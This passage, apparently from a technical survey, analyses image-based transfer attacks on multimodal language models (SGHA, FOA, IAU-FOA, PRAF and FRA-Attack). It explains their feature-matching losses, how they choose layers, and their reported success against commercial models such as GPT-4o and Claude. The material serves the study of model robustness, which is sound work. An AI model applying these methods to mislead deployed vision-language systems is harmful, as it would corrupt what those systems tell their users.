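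$$L_{\text{pos}} = 1-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\cos(u_i,v_i).$$

Two unrelated photographs rarely have the same layout. Wang, Ma and colleagues, who introduced PRAF-Attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (May 2026), argue that this loss often forces the attack to align unrelated regions. If the target has a kite in its top left corner, the loss reaches zero only when the adversarial image has kite features in that corner, although a kite anywhere would be enough for the caption.

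A small example makes this concrete. Take images of four patches, in two rows of two, and patch tokens of two numbers, the first measuring "kite" and the second "grass". Reading left to right and top to bottom, the target is

$$(1,0),\quad (0,1),\quad (0,1),\quad (0,1).$$

In the first of two adversarial images, the kite is at the bottom right, so the tokens are $(0,1), (0,1), (0,1), (1,0)$. In the second, all four tokens are $(0.25, 0.75)$, so every position has a trace of a kite but none has a distinct one.

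For the moved kite, the four cosines are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which gives a loss of 0.50. For the smeared kite, they are about 0.32, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, which gives a loss of 0.21. Matching by position therefore gives the smear a lower loss than the image that plainly contains a kite.

### Averaging the patches

SGHA-Attack avoids the problem by comparing average tokens. All three images in the example have the same average, $(0.25, 0.75)$, so moving the kite does not affect the comparison. Splitting each patch into four smaller ones with the same content gives sixteen tokens but leaves the average unchanged. Wang, Luo and colleagues say they use averages because these need no patch-to-patch correspondence and so should tolerate differences in patch size, resizing and cropping between models.

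That reason needs a qualification, because the loss always compares two images inside the same surrogate, where the patch counts already agree, and never uses the victim's patches. Averaging leaves the attack free to put the target's features wherever the source image makes that easiest. This may help transfer, but only indirectly.

Averaging makes different layouts indistinguishable. A cup on a book and a book on a cup would have the same average if their tokens were merely rearranged. In a real encoder, the averages would differ a little, because tokens also carry position and context and so change somewhat when an object moves. A bigger worry is that an attack could also reduce the averaged loss to zero by adding a faint trace of the target to every patch, without making any single patch look like the target.

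### Clustering the patches and matching the clusters

FOA-Attack, which Jia, Gao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, keeps several averages instead of one. It uses K-means to group each image's patch tokens into $n$ clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. This gives two lists of centres, $\hat u_1,\dots,\hat u_n$ and $\hat v_1,\dots,\hat v_n$, and the attack needs a way to match centres between them.

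It decides by optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest total cost. Each adversarial centre has $1/n$ units to send, each target centre has room for $1/n$, and sending a unit costs the cosine distance between the two. The transport plan $\pi$ records how much goes where:

$$L_{\text{OT}}=\min_{\pi\ge 0}\sum_{a,b}\pi_{ab}\,C_{ab},\qquad C_{ab}=1-\cos(\hat u_a,\hat v_b),\qquad \sum_b\pi_{ab}=\sum_a\pi_{ab}=\frac1n.$$

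FOA-Attack approximates the transport plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which gives each pair an initial weight of $\exp(-C_{ab}/\lambda)$ and then rescales rows and columns in turn until their sums match the required totals. With $\lambda=0.1$, a pair at distance 0.5 starts with less than 1% of the weight of a pair at distance 0. The full loss for each surrogate is the CLS token's cosine distance plus 0.2 times $L_{\text{OT}}$.

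In the four-patch example, two clusters are enough. The target and the image with the moved kite both have the centres $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the loss between them is zero. In the smeared image, both centres are $(0.25,0.75)$, and the loss is 0.37. Clustering thus discards position, as averaging does, but still distinguishes a real kite from a trace of one. Every centre has weight $1/n$ regardless of how much of the image its cluster covers, so a picture that is three quarters kite would also match this target perfectly.

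The original evidence that the clusters help is weak. On 100 images, FOA-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o 81% of the time, compared with 76% without the patch term and 78% without the CLS term. But the attack starts with three clusters and tries again with five if it fails. With three clusters only, it also succeeded 76% of the time. The pattern was the same on Claude 3.5, where the full attack succeeded 16% of the time, and the rate fell to 12% either without the patch term or with three clusters only. The gain from the patch term therefore appears only with the second attempt, and a second attempt might have helped even without clusters. The second attempt also roughly doubled the running time, from 113 to 217 minutes.

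### The October 2026 successor

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends FOA-Attack and provides a better test. Its version, IAU-FOA, still clusters one set of patch tokens per encoder and has no loss on intermediate layers. It uses ten clusters throughout, which removes the problem of the second attempt, and raises the weight of the patch term from 0.2 to 2.0.

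The main change to the matching deals with clusters that have no counterpart. Under ordinary transport, a patch of sky in the source must send its share somewhere even if the target contains nothing like sky. IAU-FOA measures each adversarial cluster's confidence by its best available match, $r_i=\max(0,\max_j \cos(\hat u_i,\hat v_j))$, and divides by the average to get $\hat r_i$. It then replaces the fixed totals with penalties:

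$$\min_{\pi\ge0}\;\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}C_{ij}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}(\log\pi_{ij}-1)+\rho\sum_i\hat r_i\,d\Big(\sum_j\pi_{ij},\tfrac1n\Big)+\rho\sum_j d\Big(\sum_i\pi_{ij},\tfrac1n\Big).$$

The second term is the smoothing the Sinkhorn algorithm relies on. The function $d$ is zero when a cluster sends or receives exactly $1/n$ and grows as the total moves away from $1/n$. A cluster whose best match is poor has a small $\hat r_i$, so the penalty for sending less than $1/n$ is small. The attack then rescales the plan so that its entries sum to one and uses them to weight the cosine distances.

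On 100 image pairs and six commercial models, IAU-FOA succeeded 85.5% of the time. The rate was 81.2% with ordinary transport and 69.2% without the patch term. Clustered patches therefore added at least 12 percentage points to an attack that already matched the CLS token, which is far more convincing than the original gain of five points.

The further 4.3-point gain from relaxed transport is less certain. In a test on three of the models, relaxing the totals equally for all clusters did no better than ordinary transport (82.0% against 82.3%), so any benefit must come from the confidence weighting. Jia, Qin and colleagues also chose their settings based on the full method's success in tests of the same size, apparently on the same pairs. Success ranged from 79.3% with eight clusters to 85.5% with ten, a larger difference than the 4.3-point gain.

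They also prove that, under two conditions, ordinary transport does better than a plan that spreads its weight evenly over all pairs of clusters. When each centre has length 1, the even plan gives the dot product of the two images' average centres, so the theorem in effect compares transport with averaging. The first condition is that the correct matches are clearly closer than the wrong ones on the surrogate. The second is that the correct matches point in a helpful direction on the victim while the wrong ones point in a harmful one. The second condition assumes much of what a theory of transfer would have to explain. The first is also demanding, since with ten clusters and $\lambda=0.1$, each correct match must be closer than any wrong one by more than about 0.26 in cosine distance.

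### Keeping only the patches that match best

PRAF-Attack returns to comparing patches in the same position but drops the pairs that match badly. At each step it computes the similarity $s_i=\cos(u_i,v_i)$ for every position and keeps the set $K$ of positions in the top share $\gamma$:

$$L_{\text{patch}}=1-\frac{1}{\lfloor\gamma P\rfloor}\sum_{i\in K}s_i.$$

The filter is much faster than optimal transport. Wang, Ma and colleagues report about 109 seconds per image for PRAF-Attack and 245 for FOA-Attack. This speed lets them apply the filter at intermediate layers, which the attack selects automatically. They add a CLS term at each of those layers and always match the CLS token at the last layer.

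The filter has an awkward property, which the four-patch example shows. With $\gamma=0.6$ it keeps two of the four patches. For the image with the moved kite, those are the two positions where both images have grass, so the loss is zero and neither kite patch counts. The filter removes bad comparisons, but nothing ensures that it keeps the target's main subject. When the subject is in the wrong place, the CLS terms have to supply it. (The attack repeats the selection at every step, so a region that starts to match can enter later.)

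Keeping only the best-matching patches seems to work in practice. Wang, Ma and colleagues varied the fraction kept, $\gamma$, from 0.1 to 1.0 on 100 pairs and four open models, and found the best results at about 0.6. Keeping every patch did worse, as did keeping 30% or fewer. Keeping the worst-matching patches instead lowered success at every ratio, especially the small ones. The researchers see this as proof that badly matched regions mislead the attack. Another possible explanation is that those regions are the hardest to change within the perturbation budget, so an attack confined to them makes little progress.

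### Matching the high-frequency part

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (May 2026) present FRA-Attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They argue that neighbouring patches are so alike that averaging them, or a cluster of them, mostly repeats what the CLS token already contains, so they want the patch term to capture what differs between patches.

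For this they use the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It rewrites a sequence as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast. FRA-Attack applies it to the list of patch tokens from the encoder's last layer:

$$F_k=\sum_{i=0}^{P-1}u_i\cos\Big[\frac{\pi}{P}\Big(i+\frac12\Big)k\Big],\qquad k=0,\dots,P-1.$$

For $k=0$ every cosine equals 1, so $F_0$ is the sum of the tokens, or $P$ times their average. For every other $k$ the cosines add up to zero, so adding the same vector to all patches leaves $F_k$ unchanged. FRA-Attack discards the components below $k=10$, including $F_0$ and therefore the token average that SGHA-Attack matches. It keeps the ten longest of the remaining components and matches them with the target's by optimal transport, giving this term 0.2 times the weight of the CLS term.

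In the example, the target's components are $F_0=(1,3)$, $F_1=(0.92,-0.92)$, $F_2=(0.71,-0.71)$ and $F_3=(0.38,-0.38)$. When the kite moves to the opposite corner, $F_1$ and $F_3$ change sign, and matching $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ gives a loss of 1.33 out of a possible 2. For the smeared kite, these three components are zero, so they have no direction to compare. The table lists the losses, where zero means that the method measures no difference from the target.

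| Patch term | Layers | Kite moved to the opposite corner | Trace of kite in every patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position by position | any | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Average (SGHA-Attack) | intermediate | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters (FOA-Attack) | last | 0 | 0.37 |
| Best-matching patches (PRAF-Attack) | intermediate | 0, with both kite patches dropped | 0.05 |
| High-frequency components (FRA-Attack) | last | 1.33 | undefined |

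So FRA-Attack is sensitive to layout, a sensitivity the other methods try to avoid. This is consistent with the maps of high-frequency energy in its own paper. Yuan and colleagues map six image pairs and find that during the attack the energy moves away from the source's subject and towards the target's layout.

It is less clear whether the selected components hold fine detail, as the FRA-Attack paper argues. Encoders list patches row by row, and ViT-B/16 has 196 patches in rows of 14. A tree trunk running down the middle of a picture therefore recurs every 14 tokens, which is the period of the component with $k=28$. FRA-Attack counts this component as high frequency, even though the trunk is a large, coarse structure. Since the attack keeps the strongest components, it may often be matching large structures across the width of the image. That could also explain why raising the cutoff from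 5 to 20 barely changed the success rate (60.0% to 60.7%).

Yuan and colleagues also claim that the components they match are orthogonal, and so carry more information than the same number of cluster centres. The cosine waves are orthogonal, but the feature vectors built from them need not be. In the example, $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ all lie along the same line.

### Does the patch term repeat the CLS token?

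PRAF-Attack's weighting test bears on this most directly. Wang, Ma and colleagues fixed the combined weight of the CLS and patch terms at the intermediate layers and varied the split, on 100 image pairs and four open models:

| Weight on CLS | Weight on patches | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 86.75% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 88.00% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 89.75% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 93.75% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 91.75% |

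Matching patches alone beat matching the CLS token alone by 5 percentage points, or 20 of 400 outcomes. InternVL3.5 had 92% either way, so the gain came from the other three models. The best mix of the two beat patches alone by eight outcomes, too few to show that the intermediate CLS term adds anything.

Every row of PRAF-Attack's test includes the last-layer CLS term, so even "patches alone" involves some whole-image matching. The test therefore compares adding more CLS matching, from earlier layers, with adding patch matching where there was none. Patches did better, which fits the idea behind FRA-Attack that a regional term should add what the CLS token lacks. But PRAF-Attack compares patches individually, so its results cannot show whether averaged or clustered patches are redundant.

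IAU-FOA's results suggest that cluster centres do more than repeat the CLS token, because removing them lowered the score by at least 12 points. A plain average of the patches likely overlaps with the CLS token, but the two are not the same vector. The average gives every patch equal weight, so a large empty sky can dominate it, whereas the CLS token is a learned mixture that may largely ignore the sky.

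FRA-Attack's results do not establish that frequency components work better than clusters. Removing the high-frequency term lowered success by 5.8 points on GPT-5.4, 2.8 on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.7 on Gemini 3 Flash, while repeated runs differed by 2 to 3 points. Yuan and colleagues cite a rise in average success from 36.5% for FOA-Attack, which uses clusters, to 54.9% for a version of FRA-Attack that has the high-frequency term but lacks its other main component, a filter that smooths the pixel gradients. They describe everything else as matched, but the FOA-Attack figure comes from their general comparison of methods. The version with the filter but no high-frequency term averaged 53.6%, so the switch from clusters to frequencies probably does not explain most of the 18-point gap.

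## Which layers to match, and how many

An attacker who matches intermediate features must choose which layers to use, and most papers describe the choice as a trade-off. Early layers respond mainly to edges, colours and textures, so matching them uses the perturbation budget to copy the target's surface appearance but little of its meaning. Late layers encode the meaning, but each model may encode it differently, so an attack on those features can overfit to the surrogate. These papers therefore place the best layer somewhere in between. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022), which introduced NAA, reports this pattern for Inception-v3, where attacking deep layers worked best on the surrogate itself but attacking middle layers transferred best.

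### ILA and the latest shared layer

When they proposed ILA, Huang, Gu and colleagues hypothesised that different models have similar features up to some layer and then diverge, and that the best layer to attack is the last one whose features other models still share.

Their test used ResNet18, a small classifier with four blocks of layers, as the surrogate. When they aimed ILA at the end of the third block, another network, SENet18, still classified 27.4% of the adversarial images correctly. When they aimed it at the end of the fourth, SENet18 classified 42.4% correctly, hardly better for the attacker than the 44.4% under plain I-FGSM. Moving one block later removed almost all of ILA's benefit, as expected under the hypothesis if the models diverge there.

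The earlier layers fit this pattern less well. If later layers were always better targets up to the point of divergence, the first convolution should be the worst choice. But targeting it left SENet18 at 34.7%, the same as targeting the second block and clearly better for the attacker than targeting the first block (42.6%). The attack was also weaker at the first block for the other two victims.

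To choose a layer without consulting any victim, they compared ILA's feature change with that of the ordinary attack $x'$ that supplies its guide. For an ILA image $x_{\text{adv}}$ aimed at one layer, they computed the ratio

$$r_k=\frac{\lVert f_k(x_{\text{adv}})-f_k(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_k(x')-f_k(x)\rVert_2}$$

at every layer $k$ of the surrogate. The ratio usually peaks at the layer ILA aimed at, but for the last layers the peak disappears. Their rule is to take the latest layer that still produces a peak. A peak means that the attack has found room to enlarge the change there, and a late layer leaves fewer subsequent layers to dampen it.

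Huang, Katsman and colleagues compared the layer this rule chose with the layer that performed best when tested on the victims. With a momentum attack as the guide, the two layers were the same in nine of twelve surrogate–victim pairs, and in the other three the rule's choice was at most 1.3 percentage points worse. With another guide it was up to 7.3 points worse. All the disagreements came from one surrogate, GoogLeNet, for which the rule chose the tenth of thirteen positions, while the fourth did slightly better with the momentum guide. A single point of divergence would not easily explain why two layers so far apart did about equally well.

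In the 2019 paper, Huang, Katsman and colleagues also explain the best layer differently. ILA pushes features along a straight line, and they argue that this works better in later layers because the guide points closer to a direction that fools several models at once and the path from features to output is closer to linear. In the last layers, however, the surrogate's decision boundary is straighter than the boundary other models would share, so the straight line suits only the surrogate. To test this, they added three linear layers near the end of ResNet18. ILA's performance declined less steeply at late layers when nonlinear steps separated the added layers.

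This explanation depends on ILA's straight guide, so there is little reason to expect the same layer to be best for other objectives. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024), whose method adds random noise to the surrogate's features during the attack, found a shallow layer best for seven of eight surrogates, including the first layer for all four convolutional networks. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021), whose method pulls features towards a target, found middle layers best for three convolutional networks and a deeper one best for DenseNet121.

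### Three layers in the upper half

SGHA-Attack matches three layers. Wang, Luo and colleagues chose them by attacking UniDiffuser, a small vision-language model, with different sets of layers from a ViT-B surrogate. Sets of several layers worked better than single layers, and three layers worked best among the sets they tried. Layers spread over the upper half of the network worked better than the last consecutive layers, and layers 7, 9 and 11 of 12 scored highest.

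They then applied the same spacing to larger encoders, using layers 14, 18 and 22 of ViT-L and 23, 30 and 37 of ViT-G. ViT-L has 24 layers and ViT-G has 40, so both sets fall about 58%, 75% and 92% of the way through. In further tests on BLIP-2 and LLaVA, these sets beat the other heuristics they tried.

SGHA-Attack sums its inner losses over the chosen layers, so unless Wang, Luo and colleagues rescaled the weights between runs, going from one layer to three also tripled the weight on inner features relative to the final output. Some of the advantage of three layers could come from this extra weight.

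In their multi-layer attack on classifiers, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the inner loss by the number of layers. They also searched for the layers instead of fixing a pattern. Using 200 held-out images, they found the best single layer, then the best second layer to add to it, and so on up to five, where the gains levelled off. They ran the search between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, using each as the victim of the other, and then used the chosen layers against all other victim models. The table gives targeted success on VGG-16, which was not used in the search, with and without an additional loss on the surrogate's output.

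| Inner layers | ResNet-50 surrogate | With output loss | DenseNet-121 surrogate | With output loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 24.9% | 20.6% | 32.7% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 37.2% | 26.3% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 41.6% | 26.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 30.7% | 42.8% | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| 5 | 31.0% | 43.5% | 44.4% | 48.0% |

Adding layers helps here, but which layer the attacker adds matters more than how many. On DenseNet-121 without the output loss, adding the third layer did not raise success, while adding the fourth, the deepest of the five, raised it by more than 16 points. With the output loss, the fourth layer added only 4.4 points, so a good part of its contribution was probably to steer the surrogate's final prediction, which the output loss also does. The gains measured with the output loss are more relevant to SGHA-Attack, which always matches the final output.

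The search only partly supports even spacing. For ResNet-50, the second layer it added was far from the first, but the fourth was right next to the first and still helped. When Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 15 broad classes instead of 1,000 narrow ones and searched again, the best five layers were all consecutive, near the end of the network. The architecture was the same, so a rule based only on relative depth would have given the same layers for both models. SGHA's rule may still work for CLIP-style encoders, which are trained in similar ways, but there is no strong reason to expect it to work for an encoder such as DINOv2.

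### Ranking layers by their gradients

PRAF-Attack replaces the fixed pattern with a ranking for each pair of images. Wang, Ma and colleagues start from the clean image and compute the gradient of the final loss with respect to the pixels. This is $g_{\text{final}}$, and the loss behind it is the last-layer CLS distance to the target, averaged over the surrogate ensemble. For each layer $l$ of each surrogate $n$, they then compute a second gradient, $g_n^{(l)}$, from the cosine distance between the two images' pooled patch features at that layer. The layer's score is

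$$S(n,l)=\cos\big(g_{\text{final}},\,g_n^{(l)}\big).$$

A layer scores high when the pixel changes that would bring it closer to the target are similar to those that would bring the final output closer. The attack uses the layers ranked first, third and fifth, and skips the second and fourth because neighbouring layers often hold nearly the same features.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the final gradient is $(1,0)$. Three layers might have these gradients:

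| Layer | Invented gradient | Cosine with the final gradient | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | (2, 1) | 0.89 | 1 |
| 7 | (5, −3) | 0.86 | 2 |
| 10 | (3, 2) | 0.83 | 3 |

Layers 10 and 11 have almost parallel gradients, with a cosine of 0.99 between them, while layer 7 would move the second pixel in the opposite direction. Taking ranks 1 and 3 therefore keeps layers 10 and 11, which are near-duplicates, and drops layer 7. Skipping ranks spreads out the scores but doesn't guarantee that the layers differ. Comparing each candidate directly with the layers already chosen would avoid duplicates more reliably.

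In a test on 100 image pairs, averaged over four open models, the layers ranked 1, 3 and 5 nevertheless beat the top three. This supports spacing the layers in some way, in line with SGHA's result. It is weaker evidence about the value of the ranking itself. A comparison with randomly drawn layers, or with a fixed set such as layers 7, 9 and 11, would be more informative about that.

Wang, Ma and colleagues repeat the layer selection at the start of each of the attack's three stages, but they always compute the gradients at the clean image and against the original target. The ranking therefore stays the same unless random cropping changes the inputs. It is unclear whether they rank the layers of all five surrogates in one list. If they do, all three chosen layers could come from the same encoder.

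### Why favour agreement with an objective that overfits?

Wang, Ma and colleagues match inner layers as well because matching only the final output limits transfer, but they choose layers whose gradients agree with the final output's. If a layer's gradient were exactly parallel to the final output's, adding it would change only the length of the total gradient. The signed update discards length, so the attack would take the same steps as before and the added layer would not improve transfer.

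In practice the agreement is probably far from perfect. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values have a typical cosine of about 0.003. A layer whose gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the final gradient would therefore agree with it far more than chance, but 99% of the layer gradient's squared length would still be orthogonal to it. High-ranking layers could add much new information without working against the final loss, which stays in the objective throughout. This seems the most natural explanation, and publishing the typical cosines would be enough to check it.

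The ranking uses the gradient at the clean image, before the attack has taken a step. If overfitting builds up over many steps, as the comparison between FGSM and I-FGSM suggests, this gradient may be a better guide than later ones.

It may also help that the final gradient is averaged over five surrogates, including CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and the encoder of a small InternVL model. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) argues that a perturbation transfers when the surrogate's gradient points in a similar direction to the victim's, and that surrogate-specific components make transfer unstable. A layer whose gradient agrees with the five-surrogate average may have fewer such components. But the average includes the layer's own surrogate, and a surrogate with unusually large gradients could dominate it. Comparing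 each layer with the average of the other four surrogates would test agreement between models more cleanly.

In *HQA-VLAttack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a feature-disruption attack that targets every layer. They weight each layer by the cosine between its CLS token and the last layer's, so later layers count for more. But they also warn that weighting high layers too heavily overfits the surrogate, so they prefer this measure to a steeper one based on how much the output changes when they skip a layer. In their ablation, equal weights lowered success, but the victim, TCL, has the same architecture as the surrogate, ALBEF. Favoring late layers could easily look better there than it would on a model less similar to the surrogate.

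PRAF-Attack's results are also hard to interpret because the paper describes the layer ranking in two ways. In the method section and the algorithm listing, the ranking compares gradients, as above. In the ablation section, it is based on the similarity between the clean and target images' features. That version would favour layers at which the two images already look alike, regardless of the final loss, and the puzzle about agreeing with the final objective would not arise. The experiments more likely used the gradient version, since the formulas and the algorithm agree on it, but the rank comparison is evidence about whichever version was actually used.

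### Choosing layers on the test victims

Wang, Luo and colleagues chose SGHA's layers on UniDiffuser and checked the rule on BLIP-2 and LLaVA. All three models are also victims in their main results. Wang, Ma and colleagues compared ranks on four open models that also appear in their main results. The finished attacks are still transfer attacks in the strict sense, but both groups used the victims' answers to help design them, so success on those models may overstate success on a model the attacker has never tested.

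ILA's comparison is a rough guide to how much this matters. Choosing the layer on the victims usually gained little or nothing over choosing it on the surrogate, though the true gain may be larger because Huang and colleagues noticed their rule on the same four networks. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* also found that a surrogate's best layers stayed similar across the victims it tested. If that holds for vision-language models, tuning on one victim mostly measures properties of the surrogate, and the resulting bias is small.

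A more serious concern with SGHA-Attack, as with the AttackVLM rerun on LLaVA, is that the surrogates may closely match the victims' encoders. UniDiffuser's encoder is a CLIP ViT-B/32, the same kind as the surrogate in the layer test, and the ViT-L and ViT-G surrogates match the encoder sizes of LLaVA and BLIP-2. If the encoders do match closely, late layers would carry less risk than they do against a different encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports 55.4% success with a surrogate that matched the victim's encoder but only 19.6% with DINOv2.

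The commercial models are a better test of both methods' layer choices, because neither paper reports choosing layers on them. Researchers could keep layer selection separate from testing on open models too by following Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues' procedure, which is to choose the layers using one surrogate and one practice victim, preferably with different encoders, and then fix them before testing on any other model.

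## Why matching internal features might transfer better

Every method of choosing layers assumes that some layers hold features the surrogate and the victim share. Wang, Luo and colleagues say that matching only the last layer "can cause overfitting to the surrogate", and Wang, Ma and colleagues say that intermediate features often contain more transferable cues. Both groups take this as a starting point and go on to build an attack. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

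1. Many different perturbations bring the surrogate's final embedding equally close to the target, and some of them work through features that only the surrogate has.
2. Different models have more in common at intermediate depth than at the output.
3. Matching features at several depths favours perturbations that work through the shared features.
4. A change in the shared features carries through to the victim's output.

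Matching internal features could still improve transfer if one of these were false, but the improvement would need a different explanation.

### An example with one shared feature

Suppose a surrogate scores an image's resemblance to the target as $s+3p$, and a victim scores it as $s+3q$. Both models have the feature $s$, but only the surrogate has $p$ and only the victim has $q$. The attacker can change the surrogate's features by a total length of 1.

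The most efficient way to raise the surrogate's score is to change each feature in proportion to its weight, which means 0.32 in $s$ and 0.95 in $p$. This raises the surrogate's score by 3.16 but the victim's by only 0.32, because changing $p$ has no effect on the victim. If the attacker instead matches an intermediate layer that holds $s$ and $p$, and the target is equally far away in both, the two features change by 0.71 each. The surrogate's score then rises by 2.83, but the victim's rises by 0.71, more than twice as much as before.

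This advantage depends on how many private features the layer holds. Suppose it holds ten, but the surrogate's score uses only one of them. Equal matching then spreads the same total length over eleven features, so $s$ changes by only 0.30 and the advantage disappears.

| What the attacker follows | Change in $s$ | Surrogate's score | Victim's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final score | 0.32 | +3.16 | +0.32 |
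| $s$ and $p$ equally | 0.71 | +2.83 | +0.71 |
| $s$ and ten private features equally | 0.30 | +1.21 | +0.30 |
| $s$ alone | 1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

More generally, let the surrogate's score give $s$ a weight of 1 and the $n$ private features weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$. The victim's score then rises by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sum_i w_i^2}}\ \text{ if the attacker follows the final score,}\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n}}\ \text{ if the attacker matches the layer equally.}$$

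Matching the layer works better for the attacker than following the final score only when the squared weights of the private features average more than 1. In the version with ten private features, one has a weight of 3 and the others 0, so the average is 0.9 and matching does slightly worse. If all ten had a weight of 3, following the final score would raise the victim's score by only 0.10, and matching would raise it three times as much. Matching can therefore help even when a layer has many private features, as long as the surrogate's output depends on them more heavily than the matching loss does.

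Real attacks complicate this in two ways. A matching loss puts the most weight on the features where the target and source differ most, and these may not be the shared ones. The budget also limits how much the pixels can change, not how much the features can change. If a tiny pixel change can produce a large change in $p$, the attack will mostly change $p$ under either objective.

### Many routes to the same embedding

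Many perturbations almost certainly lead to the same final embedding, because an image has far more numbers than an embedding. CLIP's ViT-B/32 turns 150,528 pixel values into an embedding of 512 numbers, so for very small changes, the pixels can move in at least 150,016 independent directions without changing the embedding.

Matching intermediate layers barely reduces this freedom. SGHA-Attack's layer loss adds two vectors of 768 numbers at each of three layers, or 4,608 numbers in total, which still leaves more than 145,000 free directions. Since most of the alternatives remain, intermediate matching can only help by changing which of them the gradient steps find.

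Showing whether some of these routes use private features is harder. The best evidence comes from an experiment on ILA, the attack that enlarges an existing feature change along a fixed guide. Huang, Katsman and colleagues defined an image's "best transfer direction" as the perturbation within the budget that fools the most networks in a large set. They estimated it by computing a perturbation that fools all four of their test networks. They then measured the angle, at each layer of the surrogate, between the feature change this perturbation causes and the change from an ordinary I-FGSM perturbation.

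The angle shrank with depth. Near the output, a perturbation built to fool four networks has much the same effect as one built for the surrogate alone, but at earlier layers their effects are easier to tell apart. This is what we would expect if a perturbation can produce the same output in several ways, only some of which work on other models. A loss on the output can hardly distinguish the ways that transfer from those that don't, which is a reason to look at the surrogate's internal features.

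The loss also has to favour the shared feature over the private one, not just distinguish them. When Huang, Katsman and colleagues gave ILA the four-network perturbation as its guide, the attack improved greatly at early layers but little at late ones. That guide contained information about the other networks, which a target image's features inside a single surrogate lack because they mix shared and private features in whatever proportions that model uses. In the example, the attacker could match $s$ and $p$ but had no way to pick out $s$.

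Wang, Luo and colleagues offer evidence that SGHA-Attack avoids private features. Its captions score higher than those of rival attacks under several CLIP text encoders, which they take as confirmation that it produces general features and does not overfit. But these scores compare the victim's caption with the target caption, so a higher score means the attack worked better, which could happen for any of the reasons discussed below.

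### What similarity measures can and can't show

The usual way to compare layers of different models is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Researchers run the same images through both models and collect the features at the chosen layers in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image. They subtract the average from each column and compute

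$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the two models treat the same pairs of images as similar. Rotating one model's features, or listing them in a different order, does not change it. This matters because two networks trained from different random starting points have no reason to store "kite" in the same position.

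Studies using CKA only partly support the second premise. Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers of different networks tend to be more alike than late ones. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues found that the lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT, while the ViT's last layers had no close counterpart in the ResNet. So models share more in their middle layers than in their last ones, but they share the most in their early layers, where features carry little of the target's meaning.

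Early features are shared so widely that even some models that learn no features have them. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on VGG16, a convolutional network, and tested them on simple classifiers whose only input is counts of edge directions in small cells of the image. The classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their accuracy. The one-step attack, FGSM, also did more damage than ten-step PGD to every classical classifier they tested, and they interpret this as overfitting by the iterative attack. However, they appear to have attacked the same images on which they trained the classifiers. In that case, even random noise might lower accuracy by disturbing memorised examples, and FGSM might do more damage because it generally makes larger changes than PGD.

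Similarity need not fall steadily with depth either. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models on 100 small photographs. No two models had similar features just after the projector, but by the last layer of the language model, the features of models built on the same language model were highly similar again.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and more capable. They mostly measure this by checking whether an item has the same nearest neighbours in both models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues went further in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) by translating text embeddings from one model's space into another's without any matched pairs. Such convergence would probably make every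 transfer attack easier. But if final embeddings converge too, there is less reason to match intermediate layers, because models would no longer differ most at the output.

All these measures can overlook features that matter for attacks. A feature that varies little among natural images hardly affects CKA, even if an attacker can change it a great deal. Suppose two models each have one feature that they share and one private feature that is unrelated to anything in the other model. If the shared feature varies ten times as widely as the private ones, CKA is 0.9999, even though half of each model's features are private.

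A more basic problem is that researchers usually measure similarity on natural images, and features that match on those may not match on adversarial examples. Suppose the first two pixels of every natural image are equal. Model A has a feature equal to the first pixel, and model B has one equal to the second. On natural images the two features are identical, so their CKA is exactly 1. An attacker working on model A raises only the first pixel, because the gradient for the second is zero, and model B's feature does not change.

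### Does it matter if features are rotated?

Gupta and colleagues, in a paper subtitled "Why Representation-Space Attacks Fail Where Data-Space Attacks Succeed", define a representation-space attack as one that adds a vector directly to the model's hidden features and leaves the image alone. Intermediate-layer alignment computes its loss on hidden features but changes only pixels, so by their definition it is a data-space attack, and the subtitle is not an objection to this line of work.

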